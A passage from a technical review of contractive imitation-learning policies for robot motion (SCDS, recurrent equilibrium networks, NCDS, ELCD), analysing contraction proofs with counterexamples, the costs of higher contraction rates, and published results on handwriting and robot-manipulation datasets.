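| Horizon $H$ | 20 to 50 | Finer motion and more computation |
| Smoothing $\beta$ | 0.1 | Smoother loss and more bias |

The designer also chooses between a continuous-time and a discrete-time REN. The continuous version can produce a planned state at any moment, which gives smoother motion, and the designer can trade accuracy for speed by changing the solver. The discrete version needs no solver and trained more than four times as fast on two-dimensional handwriting, but its memory use grows with the horizon. Its guarantee applies directly to the steps the computer takes, so it avoids the problem with coarse steps. Most of the published experiments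 use the continuous version.

### Does the projection preserve contraction?

Abyaneh and colleagues state that the planned motion $\hat{y}$ contracts for every parameter setting, at the same rate $\gamma$ as the latent state. Their proof treats $C$ and $g$ separately, and each part has a gap.

The first half needs a limit on how much $C$ can shrink the gap between two latent states, which it gets from the smallest eigenvalue of $C^\top C$. When $C$ has more columns than rows, as in the published settings, this eigenvalue is zero and the proof divides by zero. This happens because $C$ maps some latent directions, its kernel, to zero. Two latent states that differ only along the kernel give the same planned position now but can give different positions later.

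The linear example from the start shows this. Let the latent dynamics be

$$\dot{z} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 10 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} z,$$

and let the planned position be the average of the two latent variables, so that $C = (0.5 \;\; 0.5)$. The latent states $(0, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$ both give position 0. After one second the positions are 0 and 1.84. No finite $K$ can cover a gap that grows from nothing.

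The claim holds when the pseudoinverse gives the initial latent state. This is the shortest suitable latent state and has no component along the kernel, so the initial difference between two such rollouts has none either. In the example, the shortest latent state with average $y_0$ is $(y_0, y_0)$, and the initial distance between two rollouts is multiplied by $e^{-t}(1 + 5t)$. The distance more than doubles before it decays, but a finite $K$ bounds it. In general, let $\kappa$ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value of $C$. Before the coupling layers, the planned motion then contracts at rate $\gamma$, with an overshoot constant at most $\kappa$ times the latent one. This holds for every nonzero $C$ of any shape, although $\kappa$ has no upper limit during training.

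### Restarting the plan after a push

The repair applies only to rollouts that start from a latent state computed with the pseudoinverse and run without interruption. Abyaneh and colleagues describe the deployed policy as mapping the robot's current state to the next desired state. If a controller recomputed the latent state at every step to do this, it would erase the component along the kernel each time, and contraction would no longer be guaranteed.

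Suppose the controller in the example recomputes the latent state every 0.1 seconds. Each interval multiplies the position by $1.5\,e^{-0.1}$, or about 1.36. A robot that starts 10 cm from the goal is 2.1 metres away after one second, even if it follows every instruction perfectly. Without recomputing the latent state, the rollout from the same start gets no farther than 23 cm from the goal before returning to it.

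Even a single restart loses information. The plan for a figure of eight passes through the crossing point twice, and the latent state distinguishes the two passes but the robot's position does not. So a pseudoinverse restart at the crossing always continues in the same direction, whichever pass the robot was on.

A better response to a push is to keep the current latent state and correct only the part that the robot's position determines:

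$$z_{\text{new}} = z + C^\dagger\left(g^{-1}(y_{\text{measured}}) - C z\right).$$

If $C$ has full row rank, the new plan starts exactly at the measured state. The correction has no component along the kernel, so the new plan converges to the old one under the same bound that applies to two fresh rollouts. Without a push, the correction is zero and the plan stays the same.

### How much can the coupling layers stretch?

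For the second half of the proof, Abyaneh and colleagues cite Manchester and Slotine for the fact that invertible maps preserve contraction. As before, a finite $K$ also requires a limit on how much the map can stretch. An affine coupling layer, which both scales and shifts, generally has no such limit.

Two robots' planned positions can move apart before they converge, even with the simplest contracting latent dynamics, $\dot{z} = -z$. In an example with two latent variables and no projection, a single coupling layer with $s(z_1) = z_1$ and no shift gives the planned state $(z_1,\; z_2 e^{z_1})$. The robots start at $(-10, 0)$ and $(-10, 1)$, in centimetres, and the inverse layer gives them the latent states $(-10, 0)$ and $(-10, 22026)$. At $t = \ln 2$, about 0.7 seconds, both latent states have halved, and the second robot's planned position is $(-5,\; 11013\,e^{-5})$, or about $(-5, 74)$.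 The gap has grown from 1 cm to 74 cm, and it reaches about 8 metres before it closes.

The factor of 74 is the same for any two starts with first coordinate $-10$. From a first coordinate of $-h$, with $h > 1$, the gap grows by a factor of up to $e^{h-1}/h$, which increases without bound as $h$ increases. The two-variable system that separated stability from contraction has the same growth. So SCDS can also represent policies that do not contract over the whole plane.

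Limiting the scale isn't enough, because the scale still depends on $z_1$, and a small change in $z_1$ moves the output by an amount proportional to $z_2$. Dinh and colleagues compute $s$ with a tanh multiplied by a learned number, which keeps $s$ within a fixed range once training ends. If the example used $s(z_1) = \tanh(z_1)$ instead of $s(z_1) = z_1$, the layer would never scale by more than $e$ or less than $1/e$. Yet two robots that start 1 mm apart, at $(0, 100)$ and $(0.1, 100)$, would be 24 mm apart at $t = \ln 2$. If they started at ten times the height, the ratio of the later distance to the starting distance would be ten times as large.

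Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, proved that, in general, an affine coupling layer with a non-constant scale has limits on its stretching within every bounded region but no global limits. They also showed that the inverse can fail numerically on unfamiliar data: a deep image model built from such layers could reconstruct all images like those it was trained on, but its inverse produced infinite values for every image of random noise. The SCDS stack is much shallower and its data have far fewer dimensions, so overflow is less likely. However, SCDS applies the inverse to the robot's starting state, which may be far from the training data after a push. The latent coordinate of 22,026 in the example comes from the same mechanism.

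If the starting states lie in a bounded set, their latent trajectories also stay in a bounded set, so $\hat{y}$ still contracts at rate $\gamma$ with a finite $K$. This holds for every parameter setting and covers any real workspace. However, $K$ depends on the set of starting states and on the learned weights, and training does not limit it.

### Layers with limited stretching

The simplest repair is to drop the scaling and keep only the shift, $y_2 = w_2 + t(w_1)$. Behrmann and colleagues show that this additive layer has global limits whenever $t$ has a Lipschitz bound, as any network with standard activations does. SCDS with additive layers would therefore contract over the whole space with a finite $K$ for every parameter setting. To keep $K$ small, the designer must also limit the Lipschitz bound of $t$, for example by normalising its weight matrices. With a bound of 1, each layer contributes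 a factor of at most 2.6 to $K$, so four layers contribute up to 47 and eight layers up to about 2200.

An additive layer never changes volumes, which makes it less flexible. Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024), in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*, offer a more general alternative called the BiLipNet. It is a directly parameterised network $g$ that satisfies

$$\mu\,\|w - w'\| \le \|g(w) - g(w')\| \le \nu\,\|w - w'\|$$

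for all $w$ and $w'$, with positive limits $\mu$ and $\nu$ that the designer can set in advance. A map with such limits on both sides is bi-Lipschitz, and the ratio $\tau = \nu/\mu$ is its distortion. The network alternates rotations or reflections, which have a distortion of 1, with layers of the form $\mu_k w + h_k(w)$, where the construction keeps $h_k$ from ever reversing a gap or stretching it too far. The limits of successive layers multiply.

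If a BiLipNet replaced the coupling layers in SCDS, the planned motion would contract over the whole space at rate $\gamma$, with an overshoot constant at most $\kappa\tau$ times the latent one. Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester use the Cayley transform, a formula that turns free parameters into a matrix with orthonormal columns. If the designer uses the transpose of this matrix as $C$, then $C$ has full row rank and $\kappa = 1$ for every parameter setting, which removes $\kappa$ from the bound.

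However, a BiLipNet has no closed-form inverse, so an iterative solver has to find $g^{-1}(y_0)$, and training has to differentiate through the result. The extra computation is probably modest, because SCDS needs the inverse only once per rollout. At each planned state it evaluates $g$ itself, which is explicit.

Some evidence from image classification suggests that a tight limit on distortion need not make imitation worse. Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester compared their network, the BiLipNet, with an older design that controls stretching by normalising each weight matrix. On a standard set of small photographs, the BiLipNet reached 84.5% accuracy with a distortion bound of 18.6, while the older design reached 76.7% with a bound of about 2.3 million. Planning a robot's motion is a different problem, however, and the published SCDS experiments all use affine coupling layers.

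Limiting $\tau$ and $\kappa$ does not bound the latent overshoot constant, so a designer who wants a bound on $K$ before training also has to limit the condition number of the REN's metric.

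## What does the contraction rate control, and what does it cost?

The contraction rate $\gamma$, together with the overshoot constant $K$, limits how long a plan takes to recover from a push and how far a steady disturbance can shift it. The demonstrations set a maximum $\gamma$ for any given $K$, so a policy with a rate above that maximum must either imitate them less accurately or overshoot more.

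### Recovery time

Suppose a push displaces the arm by 10 cm. After $t$ seconds the remaining gap is at most $10Ke^{-\gamma t}$ cm, which falls to 1 cm when $e^{\gamma t} = 10K$. Recovery to 1 cm therefore takes at most

$$t = \frac{\ln(10K)}{\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma = 2$ per second, the first tenfold reduction takes 1.15 seconds if $K = 1$ and 2.35 seconds if $K = 11$. The larger $K$ adds a one-time delay of $\ln(K)/\gamma$, and each further tenfold reduction takes 1.15 seconds whatever $K$ is.

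*A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* defines contraction rates in the system's metric $P$, so converting a rate into a recovery time for an error measured in centimetres requires knowing $P$.

### A disturbance that does not stop

Now suppose the arm follows the policy's velocity commands, but a calibration error adds a drift of up to $d$ to every command. Compare its motion with an undisturbed copy. In the weighted distance $V$ of a constant metric, contraction shrinks the gap at rate $\gamma$ while the drift adds at most $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,d$ per second, where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are again the extreme eigenvalues of $P$:

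$$\dot{V} \le -\gamma V + \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,d.$$

If the two motions start together, $V$ can grow only until the terms balance, at $V = \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,d/\gamma$. Dividing by $\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$ converts this to ordinary distance, so the deviation never exceeds

$$\frac{Kd}{\gamma}.$$

Tsukamoto and colleagues prove the same bound for metrics that vary with state and time. With $\gamma = 2$, a drift of 1 cm per second shifts the arm by at most 5 mm if $K = 1$ and at most 5.5 cm if $K = 11$. The bound is proportional to $K$, whereas the recovery time depends on $K$ only through its logarithm.

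In the linear example from the start, where the off-diagonal entry is 10, a metric with overshoot constant $K$ certifies a rate of $1 - 5/K$. All rows of the table except the last use different metrics for the same system.

| $K$ | Certified $\gamma$ (per second) | Recovery from 10 cm to 1 cm | Deviation under a 1 cm/s drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.167 | 24.6 s | 36 cm |
| 10 | 0.5 | 9.2 s | 20 cm |
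| 34 | 0.853 | 6.8 s | 40 cm |
| 1000 | 0.995 | 9.3 s | 1005 cm |
| True worst case | – | 6.5 s | 10.1 cm (constant drift) |

The highest rate gives by far the worst drift bound. The best metric also depends on which quantity is being bounded, since $K = 10$ gives the tightest limit on drift and $K = 34$ gives the tightest limit on recovery time. An engineer who saw only $\gamma = 0.995$ and assumed $K = 1$ would expect the drift to shift the arm by about 1 cm, a tenth of the shift it can actually cause.

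For this reason, Tsukamoto and colleagues design tracking controllers by searching for a metric with a low condition number at a fixed rate $\gamma$, then repeating the search for different rates, rather than simply maximising $\gamma$. The objective can also penalise the feedback gain, because reducing the error further takes more control effort. Training a REN on an imitation loss has no comparable step, so nothing in it keeps $K/\gamma$ small.

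A higher contraction rate $\gamma$ reduces the effect of random noise less than it reduces the effect of drift. With a constant metric and noise of intensity $g$, the stochastic version of the theorem limits the long-run mean squared deviation to $K^2g^2/(2\gamma)$. The bound on the typical deviation therefore falls as $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$, so halving it takes four times the rate.

### Seconds, rollouts and time steps

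Playing a policy back twice as fast turns $\dot{x} = f(x)$ into $\dot{x} = 2f(x)$. The paths and $K$ stay the same, and $\gamma$ doubles. A displaced arm recovers in half the time, but it also covers twice as much of the task per second, so it rejoins the demonstrated path at the same place. How far along the path the arm recovers therefore depends on $\gamma$ times the duration of the motion. Faster playback halves the effect of an external drift, but it doesn't reduce the effect of errors in the learned velocity, because those errors double along with the rate.

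Abyaneh and colleagues list contraction rates $\gamma$ from 1.0 to 18.6 for SCDS without giving a unit. The proof of their loss bound assigns time $i/H$ to the $i$th of $H$ states, so the whole rollout lasts one unit of time. If the listed rates use that unit, they correspond to 0.2 to 3.7 per second for a five-second motion.

A discrete-time policy has a factor $\rho$ per step instead. Sampling a continuous policy every $\Delta t$ seconds multiplies the bound by $e^{-\gamma\Delta t}$ at each step, so

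$$\rho = e^{-\gamma\,\Delta t}, \qquad \gamma = -\frac{\ln\rho}{\Delta t}.$$

A contraction factor of 0.95 per step corresponds to a rate of 0.51 per second for a policy that runs ten times a second, and 5.1 per second for one that runs a hundred times a second. In discrete time, the drift bound becomes $Kd_{\text{step}}/(1-\rho)$, where $d_{\text{step}}$ is the largest displacement the disturbance adds in one step. With $\gamma = 2$, $K = 1$, steps of 0.1 seconds and a drift of 1 cm per second, the bound is 0.55 cm, close to the continuous-time bound of 0.5 cm.

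The conversion assumes exact solutions of the differential equation, and a high rate makes problems from coarse solver steps harder to avoid. With 20 steps per rollout, Euler's method is unstable for any decay rate above 40. For Euler's method to remain stable, a linear latent system with a guaranteed rate of 18.6 would need all its decay rates to be between 18.6 and 40, so they could not vary much.

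### How the demonstrations limit the rate

Suppose two demonstrations start 10 cm apart and are still 2 cm apart after 3 seconds. If a policy reproduces both exactly, its bound has to allow that gap, so $2 \le 10Ke^{-3\gamma}$, or

$$\gamma \le \frac{\ln(5K)}{3}.$$

With $K = 1$ the rate can be at most 0.54 per second. The same calculation applies to every pair of demonstrations. If the policy's state is the robot's state, it also applies between any two times $s < t$, since the states at time $s$ count as new starting states. Writing $\Delta$ for the gap between the demonstrations,

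$$\gamma \le \frac{1}{t-s}\,\ln\frac{K\,\|\Delta(s)\|}{\|\Delta(t)\|},$$

and the pair of times with the smallest right-hand side sets the limit. With $K = 1$, a single moment at which two demonstrations move apart rules out every positive rate.

If the designer imposes a higher rate anyway, say $\gamma = 2$ with $K = 1$, two rollouts that start at the demonstrated states are at most 0.25 mm apart after 3 seconds. The demonstrations are 2 cm apart at that time, so at least one rollout misses its demonstration by almost 1 cm, however long training continues. When demonstrations end at different places, a policy with a high rate can do little better than steer towards a point between them.

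Even a single demonstration limits the contraction rate $\gamma$, because an unforced policy's speed at time $t$ is at most $Ke^{-\gamma t}$ times its initial speed. People often begin a movement slowly and then speed up. If a hand moves at 5 cm per second at first and 20 cm per second one second later, a policy whose state is only the hand's position needs $K \ge 4e^{\gamma}$, which is about 7 at a rate of 0.54 and about 30 at a rate of 2. No policy with $K = 1$ can reproduce this motion exactly at any positive rate.

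### What a higher rate costs

A larger $K$ relaxes the limit on the rate. In the example with two demonstrations, $K = 11$ allows a rate of 1.34 per second instead of 0.54. However, the bound after 3 seconds is still 2 cm, because the data require it to be at least that large. The policy with the higher rate has a looser bound before then and a tighter one only afterwards, so it offers no better guarantee for a task that lasts 3 seconds.

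Similarly, with a learned change of coordinates, the dynamics can contract quickly in the latent space while the output map stretches small latent gaps into the larger ones in the demonstrations. Abyaneh and colleagues acknowledge that a higher rate makes the policy less expressive, and rely on the coupling layers to compensate. But in the robot's own coordinates, $K$ includes this stretching. To reproduce the two demonstrations at a rate of 2, any policy needs a $K$ of at least $0.2e^{6}$, or about 81, whether that comes from its metric or its output map.

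At the top published rate, 18.6 per rollout, the guaranteed bound on latent speed is about 11,000 times smaller halfway through the motion than at the start. If the pen is then moving as fast as it did at the start, the latent overshoot, the projection and the coupling layers must together compensate for that drop. The extra latent states help because the projection can hide much of the initial latent motion, but a policy that fits well at this rate probably still has a large $K$ somewhere.

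### Should training choose the rate?

The designer can fix $\gamma$ or let gradient descent adjust it with the other parameters. Writing $\gamma = e^s$, where $s$ can be any real number, keeps $\gamma$ positive, so training stays unconstrained. But the imitation loss alone does not favor a high rate. Every system that contracts at rate 2 also contracts at rate 1 with the same $K$, so lowering the guaranteed rate only enlarges the set of available networks. The lowest achievable imitation loss therefore stays the same or rises as $\gamma$ increases.

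Abyaneh and colleagues add a term to the loss that should favour higher rates. As printed, the new loss is

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{aug}} = \hat{\mathcal{L}} - \mu\left(\frac{1}{(\gamma-\gamma_0)^2} - c\right),$$

where $\gamma_0$ is a baseline rate, and $\mu$ and $c$ are constants. For positive $\mu$ the sign is wrong. Minimising this loss makes the fraction as large as possible, which pulls $\gamma$ towards $\gamma_0$. With $\gamma_0 = 1$ and $\mu = 1$, lowering $\gamma$ from 3 to 1.1 reduces the added term by almost 100, and it has no lower limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The paper's plots show faster convergence after training with this term, so the code probably uses the opposite sign or a negative $\mu$.

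With the sign reversed, the term pushes $\gamma$ up if it starts above $\gamma_0$ and down if it starts below. The push fades quickly with distance and is a thousand times weaker at $\gamma_0 + 10$ than at $\gamma_0 + 1$. The final rate then depends on $\mu$, $\gamma_0$ and the starting value as well as on the demonstrations, so to learn the rate, the designer has to choose three values instead of one.

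A learned rate $\gamma$ can also be high merely because the policy completes the motion early in the rollout and then waits at the goal. Dynamic time warping largely ignores speed, so this raises the loss only slightly, and only because fewer planned states lie along the path. Such a policy recovers in less time, but at no earlier point along the path.

Fixing the rate based on the task seems more sensible. If the arm has to recover from 10 cm to 1 cm within a second, $\gamma$ must be at least $\ln(10K)$, or 2.3 per second for $K = 1$. Before training, the designer can check this rate against the limit from the demonstrations. After training, they can bound $K$ and retrain if the recovery is too slow. *ContractionPPO* instead derives a lower bound on the rate from Lipschitz limits on its policy and metric networks.

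### A bound on the loss from new starting states

Abyaneh and colleagues also use $\gamma$ and $K$ to predict how well SCDS imitates from a start that no demonstration contains. Let $R$ be an upper limit on the sum of the distances from the new start to the $M$ demonstrated starts. Let $E_m$ be the mean squared error between the $m$th demonstration and the policy's own rollout from the same start, and let $\lambda_m$ be the inverse-square distance weights from training. Their theorem states that the weighted loss $\mathcal{E}$ from the new start satisfies

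$$\mathcal{E} \le \sum_m \lambda_m E_m + \frac{K^2R^2}{M}\,S, \qquad S = \frac{1}{H}\,\frac{1 - e^{-2\gamma}}{1 - e^{-2\gamma/H}}.$$

The first term is the training error. The second bounds how far the new rollout can be from the rollouts that start at the demonstrated states. $S$ is the average of $e^{-2\gamma t}$ over the $H$ states. The theorem applies to mean squared error between trajectories of equal length, so it does not cover the soft-DTW loss.

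With $H = 50$, raising $\gamma$ from 1.0 to 18.6 reduces $S$ from 0.44 to 0.038. Because $K$ enters as a square, this reduction is fully cancelled if $K$ grows by a factor of 3.4 as $\gamma$ rises.

The proof wrongly combines the two terms with a triangle inequality for mean squared error, which squared error does not satisfy. For the points 0, 1 and 2, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

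The theorem itself also fails in a small example. Take the policy $\dot{y} = -y$, which has $\gamma = K = 1$, and one demonstration with two recorded states, 1 and then 0, half a unit of time apart. Starting from 2, the policy gives 2 and then 1.21, so the loss is 1.24. The training error is 0.18 and the second term of the bound is 0.68, so the stated bound is 0.87, which is less than the loss.

Putting a factor of 2 on both terms corrects the result, since $(a+b)^2 \le 2a^2 + 2b^2$. A tighter bound follows from the root mean squared error, which obeys the triangle inequality, unlike the mean squared error. If $A$ and $B$ are the two terms, the loss is at most $(\sqrt{A} + \sqrt{B})^2$. This bound is 1.58 in the small case and never exceeds $2A + 2B$.

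Another step in the proof is also looser than necessary, because $R^2/M^2$ can replace $R^2/M$. For starts at distances of 1 and 3 cm, the weighted mean squared distance is 1.8, while $R^2/M^2$ is 4 and $R^2/M$ is 8. With several demonstrations, this improvement can outweigh the factor of 2.

| Demonstrations | Measured loss from new starts | Published bound | Bound with the factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
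| Handwriting, position | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Handwriting, position and velocity | 1.09 | 1.33 | 2.66 |
| Robot manipulation, 6 dimensions | 0.89 | 1.43 | 2.86 |
| Robot manipulation, 14 dimensions | 2.68 | 2.91 | 5.82 |

The measured losses lie below even the published bounds, so the error did not show up in the experiments. Neither column of bounds is a certificate, because Abyaneh and colleagues estimated $K$ by random sampling. The largest separation in a sample cannot exceed the largest possible one, and may fall far below it in many dimensions. If a policy stretches one direction out of 14 by a factor of 10 and leaves the others unchanged, a gap in a random direction typically grows by a factor of about 2.8. A certificate requires an upper bound on $K$, which the designer could compute from the REN's metric, the projection and limits on how much the coupling layers stretch.

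Some input to the published bound appears to have been too small. The handwriting set has seven demonstrations of each motion. If the policies trained on all seven, the two improvements to the proof together lower the bound for position and velocity from 1.33 to about 0.4. Even if one demonstration accounted for all the training error, the bound would be only about 0.74. Both values are below the measured loss of 1.09, which is impossible for a valid bound. The most obvious explanation is that the sampled $K$ was too low.

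## How well do contractive policies perform in experiments?

From unfamiliar starting points, SCDS stays several times closer to handwriting demonstrations than stable policies that do not guarantee contraction. The evidence from robot tasks is much weaker, and the published comparisons between contractive policies contradict each other.

### The data and the unfamiliar starts

Abyaneh and colleagues tested SCDS on two public datasets. For the LASA handwriting dataset, a person drew 30 shapes on a tablet, seven times each, from different starting points to a common end point. LASA-2D contains the pen's position, and LASA-4D adds its velocity.

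The Robomimic dataset contains recordings of people steering robot arms by remote control through four tasks: Lift (picking up a cube), Can (moving a can into a bin), Square (fitting a square nut onto a peg) and Transport (passing an object between two arms). The recordings average 48 samples for Lift and 469 for Transport. Abyaneh and colleagues used a 6D version of the data, which describes the gripper's position and orientation, and a 14D version, which describes the positions and velocities of seven joints.

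Each out-of-sample start was a random point within a ball around the starting state of a randomly chosen demonstration. The ball's radius was 10% of that state's norm (its distance from the origin). In LASA-2D the origin is the goal, so if a motion starts 40 cm from its goal, the test starts lie within 4 cm of the demonstrated start. A harder LASA test raised the radius to 25%, or 10 cm in this example. In Robomimic the origin is not the goal, so 10% could be a large or a small displacement compared with the length of the motion.

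### Errors from unfamiliar starts

The tests compared SCDS with three other policies. Behavioural cloning fits the demonstrator's action at each recorded state and does not guarantee stability. SNDS (stable neural dynamical system) trains its policy together with a second network whose output must decrease along every rollout until the robot reaches the goal. A Euclideanizing flow passes a simple stable system through a learned invertible map. Both SNDS and the Euclideanizing flow guarantee that every rollout reaches the goal.

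All four policies reproduced the handwriting well from the demonstrated starts, with mean squared errors of 0.02 to 0.04 on LASA-2D and 0.03 to 0.05 on LASA-4D. From unfamiliar starts, the errors were very different.

| Test starts | SCDS | Euclideanizing flow | SNDS | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASA-2D, within 10% | 0.32 | 1.78 | 2.73 | 8.63 |
| LASA-2D, within 25% | 0.57 | 2.67 | 4.64 | 13.81 |
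| LASA-4D, within 10% | 1.09 | 2.33 | 3.65 | 19.25 |
| LASA-4D, within 25% | 1.44 | 4.19 | 6.57 | 32.73 |
| Robomimic-6D, within 10% | 0.89 | 1.15 | 1.58 | 11.05 |
| Robomimic-14D, within 10% | 2.68 | 11.10 | 6.88 | 44.98 |

SCDS had the lowest error in every row. The best alternative's error was more than five times as high on LASA-2D, where the ratio was largest, and about 2.6 times as high on Robomimic-14D. On Robomimic-6D, the difference was small compared with the spread of the results (0.89 ± 0.26 for SCDS and 1.15 ± 0.81 for the Euclideanizing flow). SCDS also had the lowest soft-DTW error on every dataset, so its advantage doesn't come only from better timing.

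The jump in SCDS's error on LASA-2D, from 0.02 to 0.32, probably overstates how much the policy deteriorates. When a rollout begins at a demonstrated start, the loss compares it with only one demonstration. From any other start, the inverse-square weights bring in the remaining demonstrations too, so the loss also includes the differences between demonstrations. The results with the larger radius fit this explanation. If the error came entirely from the initial displacement and grew with the square of that displacement, increasing the radius from 10% to 25% would multiply the error by 6.25, but it grew by a factor of only 1.8. The extra comparisons affect every policy, so they probably make SCDS's relative advantage look smaller than it is.

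On Robomimic, much of the error is present even from demonstrated starts, where SCDS had an error of 0.56 in 6D and 1.68 in 14D. The other three policies had similar errors in 6D, between 0.50 and 0.65. The error probably arises because the demonstrations end in different places and neither version of the state includes the position of the can, so a policy can only learn a compromise. Abyaneh and colleagues describe SCDS as learning to contract to an average behaviour when it trains on many of these demonstrations.

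### How much of the advantage comes from contraction?

The comparison with the stable policies doesn't isolate the effect of contraction, because the other policies had different architectures and also trained on velocities. In addition, SCDS trained on the soft-DTW loss, one of the two evaluation measures.

Jaffe and colleagues also point out that the Euclideanizing flow's latent dynamics descend a convex function and are therefore weakly contracting. This means that the distance between rollouts, measured in the policy's own metric, never grows but need not shrink at any fixed rate. The Euclideanizing flow's large errors may come partly from its learned map.

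In a more controlled test, Abyaneh and colleagues replaced the REN inside SCDS with an ordinary recurrent network and kept the rest of the policy. On both LASA and Robomimic, some rollouts from unfamiliar starting points then diverged, and the distance between neighbouring rollouts grew over time. They report these results only in plots. Because the replacement network guarantees neither stability nor contraction, the test shows that SCDS needs some guarantee from its latent dynamics, but it doesn't show that stability alone would be insufficient. A stable but non-contracting latent system would have been a better control.

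Removing the coupling layers raised SCDS's error from 0.56 to 1.24 on Robomimic-6D and from 1.68 to 3.49 on Robomimic-14D. Using a REN with more neurons brought the errors back down to 0.45 and 1.81, as it did on handwriting. However, all these errors were measured from demonstrated starting points, so they don't show how well the policy recovers from a push. The version without coupling layers might recover better, because coupling layers can stretch small gaps into large ones. In a separate test on one handwriting motion, adding latent states improved imitation.

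Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues compared NCDS with three other methods by plotting the average distance over time between five rollouts that began near each other. Only the NCDS rollouts approached each other steadily from the start, and the paper concludes that NCDS is the only contractive method of the four. The plot cannot support that conclusion, because distances in a contractive system can increase temporarily if the overshoot constant is above 1, and five rollouts cannot establish contraction everywhere. The plot does suggest that a trained NCDS can behave like a contracting system near its data, even though its construction does not guarantee contraction.

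### Predicting a pendulum beyond the training data

Martinelli and colleagues compared how well a contracting REN and an unconstrained version of the same network predicted the motion of a simulated half-metre pendulum with friction. They trained the networks on 200 swings, using noisy measurements of the angle and angular velocity at random moments during the first 3 seconds. They then tested the predictions over 8 seconds.

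In the plotted example, the unconstrained network becomes unstable when it predicts beyond 3 seconds. The contracting network keeps following the pendulum as its swing dies down, and its predictions from slightly different starting points converge. The unconstrained network can represent more systems, so it should be able to fit the first 3 seconds at least as well, but those 3 seconds contain little information about what happens later. The contraction requirement supplied that information, because a real pendulum with friction comes to rest.

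That information is correct for only some starting states. A pendulum is at equilibrium both hanging down and balanced upside down, but a contracting system can have only one equilibrium. Two pendulums released just to either side of the top fall in opposite directions, while a contracting model has to bring their predicted angles together. The network can therefore be accurate for swings that stay away from the top, but it must be wrong somewhere near it.

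Martinelli and colleagues also trained ten contracting networks on measurements taken at different random times. They describe the test losses as similar, but they range from 0.00037 to 0.0091, a factor of 25. The timing of the measurements seems to have mattered quite a lot, although none of the networks failed.

### The cost of a higher rate and of training

The Snake motion is a long, handwriting-like path with rapid changes of direction, which makes it harder than most LASA shapes. On it, SCDS had an average dynamic time warping error of 0.074 with a low contraction rate and 0.097 with a high one. The higher rate increased the imitation error by about 30%, in line with the theoretical trade-off. Both errors are lower than the 0.158 that Abyaneh and colleagues quote for SNDS. They don't give a comparable number for the benefit of the higher rate.

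SCDS takes much longer to train than the alternatives. The table gives training times in seconds on one high-end graphics card, with the same number of passes through the data for every method.

| Policy | LASA-2D | Robomimic-14D |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 57 | 103 |
| SNDS | 157 | 882 |
| Euclideanizing flow | 417 | 1150 |
| SCDS, discrete time | 382 | 857 |
| SCDS, continuous time | 1795 | 2711 |

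The continuous version took about 30 times as long to train as behavior cloning on LASA-2D. Abyaneh and colleagues say that it typically needs less than half as many training passes to perform equally well, which would cut its training time from half an hour to about 15 minutes. Either time is short for a policy that trains once and then runs for months. The discrete version trained slightly faster than both of the other stable policies on Robomimic-14D, so the differential equation solver slows training, rather than the contraction guarantee.

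### Which contracting policy imitates best?

Abyaneh and colleagues did not compare SCDS with NCDS because no official code for NCDS was available. Jaffe and colleagues had the same problem and wrote their own version of NCDS to compare with ELCD. The NCDS and ELCD papers both use LASA and a Euclideanizing flow, so their results should be broadly consistent.

They are not. The two papers scale their errors differently, so the numbers are comparable only within a paper.

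| Dataset | NCDS paper: flow | NCDS paper: NCDS | ELCD paper: flow | ELCD paper: NCDS | ELCD paper: ELCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASA-2D | 0.72 | 1.37 | 1.05 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| LASA-4D | 3.23 | 0.98 | 2.24 | 2.19 | 0.80 |
| LASA-8D | 10.22 | 2.28 | 2.66 | 5.04 | 1.52 |

In two dimensions, Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues found the flow more accurate than NCDS, while Jaffe and colleagues found it less accurate. In eight dimensions, each group found the opposite. In each paper, the policy its authors designed is the most accurate in eight dimensions. The implementation is one possible cause of the disagreement. Jaffe and colleagues could not get reasonable results when they trained the coordinate map before the dynamics, as the original method does, so they trained both together.

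The dataset names are also misleading. In the NCDS and ELCD papers, LASA-4D consists of two separate handwriting motions joined into one state, and LASA-8D consists of four. In the SCDS paper, LASA-4D consists of the position and velocity of one motion, so the LASA-4D results in that paper are for a different task from those in the other two.

NCDS had another advantage in its own higher-dimensional tests, because it learned the dynamics in a two-dimensional latent space while the other policies had to learn them in all four or eight dimensions. Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues credit the latent space for its better results, so those results are not evidence for contraction. The compression does seem powerful. After a single demonstration, NCDS also used two latent dimensions to reproduce a tennis forehand with 44 joint angles on an animated figure.

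ELCD also had the lowest average error on simulated pendulums with several links. With two links, its error was 0.03, compared with 0.17 for the flow and 1.35 for NCDS. Jaffe and colleagues attribute this to the rotation term in ELCD, which lets it represent oscillations. With eight links, however, ELCD and the flow were effectively tied, at 0.44 ± 0.09 and 0.45 ± 0.01.

These comparisons measure imitation from the demonstrated starting points, so they provide little evidence about recovery. The error measure also ignores the order of the points. Both papers call it dynamic time warping, but their formulas match each point with the nearest point on the other trajectory, so a robot that traced the whole path backwards would get a perfect score.

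In their extended paper, Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery by starting 100 rollouts of 1000 steps each from a grid around the demonstrations and counting the steps outside the region the demonstrations cover. Across five shapes, the original NCDS averaged 436 to 516 steps outside, compared with 105 to 255 for a version that learns a separate minimum contraction rate for each coordinate. But in a related test on a two-dimensional motion, the slowest measured contraction rate was almost the same for both versions, at 0.010 and 0.012. The slowest rate may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly a typical rollout returns.

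ELCD was run on two shapes in this test. It reached the demonstrated region sooner than the original NCDS on one shape but did worse on the other, and the new version of NCDS did better than ELCD on both. Some ELCD rollouts made extra turns before they converged. However, the NCDS network was much larger, with two layers of 500 neurons, while ELCD used its recommended setting of 16. Counting steps also favors faster policies, since a policy that follows the same paths twice as fast spends half as many steps outside the region.

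### Tests on robots

Only NCDS and its extension ran on a physical robot, a seven-joint Franka arm.

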